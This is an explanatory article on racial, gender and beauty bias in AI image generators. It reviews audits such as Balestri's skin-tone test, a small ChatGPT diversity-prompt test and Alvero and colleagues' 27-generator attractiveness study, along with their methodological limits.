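Warm light or a colour filter can make the same skin look darker or paler by more than one step on the Monk scale. To reduce this error, Balestri's program corrected each picture's colours using its background, located the skin with facial landmarks, and measured its colour in a colour space designed so that equal distances look about equally different to the eye. Makeup can still shift the result.

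GPT Image 1.5 did much worse in Balestri's test than GPT-4o did in OpenAI's ten months earlier, when 67% of the individuals GPT-4o drew were white, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Chance can't explain a gap that large in 1,600 pictures, though differences between the tests might. OpenAI's prompts included occupations, while Balestri's asked only for a person, and the two tests used different classifiers. Balestri also sent prompts through Microsoft's Azure API, so a chatbot may not have expanded them first. Finding out whether the newer model is more skewed would require running both models on the same prompts by the same route.

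*How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* (Mind the Product, 2026) reports a much smaller test of ChatGPT itself. The test, run in April 2026, used a new account with all personalisation switched off and generated one picture for each of 11 roles. Nine pictures showed white people, and the other two showed an Asian line cook and a Latino janitor. Seven of the 11 showed men. With one picture per role, these counts prove little. A generator equally likely to show a man or a woman would produce at least seven men about 27% of the time.

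In the second round, the author added an instruction to avoid stereotypes and "depict a representative person", and the system replaced one default person with another. By the article's count, all 11 pictures then showed women, although it elsewhere describes the line cook as still a man. Even if only ten were women, that would be very unlikely by chance. Nine of the 11 had the same short dark hair, and nine had features that the author found racially ambiguous.

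This is a predictable result of correcting pictures one at a time. Each request ran in a separate chat, so the system had no record of its earlier pictures, and if it counters the stereotype with the same kind of person every time, the set will be uniform. A random draw or a fixed allocation across several pictures avoids this. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* found a similar effect in xAI's Grok-2 Image, where diversity instructions often produced uniform results, while Google's Imagen 4 produced much more varied ones. That study covered only five occupations.

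Users also still complain about unwanted variety. Popular AI cites one who reported in September 2025 that Adobe's Firefly generator mixed ethnicities in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions. Like the Gemini screenshots, such reports don't show how often the failure occurs.

In the largest recent audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested how 27 generators released since 2022 depict people when the prompt names their group. The generators included OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (popularly called Nano Banana 2). The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic or national labels with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. The researchers scored the resulting 51,300 faces with programs trained to predict how people would rate a face's attractiveness.

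In all 27 generators, faces from prompts for white people scored higher on both of the team's main measures than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people. Because the scoring programs might be biased, Alvero and colleagues also scored photographs of real people. The gaps between white and Black faces on the two measures were 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated pictures. Bias in the programs could explain the gaps in the photographs, but not easily why the gaps in the generated pictures were larger.

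The team also had 550 US adults rate 1,374 of the faces. The raters found the output of all 23 generators with enough rated pictures more attractive than the photographs. But their ratings agreed only moderately with the programs' scores, which are the evidence for the racial ranking.

The finding matters for any correction that adds labels to prompts. If a system turns "a doctor" into "a Nigerian doctor" for a fifth of its pictures, it can match its target distribution exactly and still give the Nigerian doctors less flattering faces than the white ones. None of the scores OpenAI published in 2025 would show this difference.

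In a hiring simulation with 570 US adults, Alvero and colleagues found that participants rated real candidates as less trustworthy and less hireable after seeing candidates with very attractive AI-generated faces. They also advanced fewer of the real candidates to interview. Retouched photographs did not have these effects.

Neither of the two larger audits replaces the missing company figures. Balestri measured default shares, but both companies have since released newer models. Alvero and colleagues tested newer models, but their prompts specified race and sex, so the results can't show whom a generator draws when the user specifies neither. *BiasIG* has thousands of prompts that leave such details open, but it tested them on openly available models. Anyone could repeat OpenAI's 2025 method on its current generator by running each prompt in a list 20 times, but they could not check the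 result against OpenAI's own because the company never released its full list.
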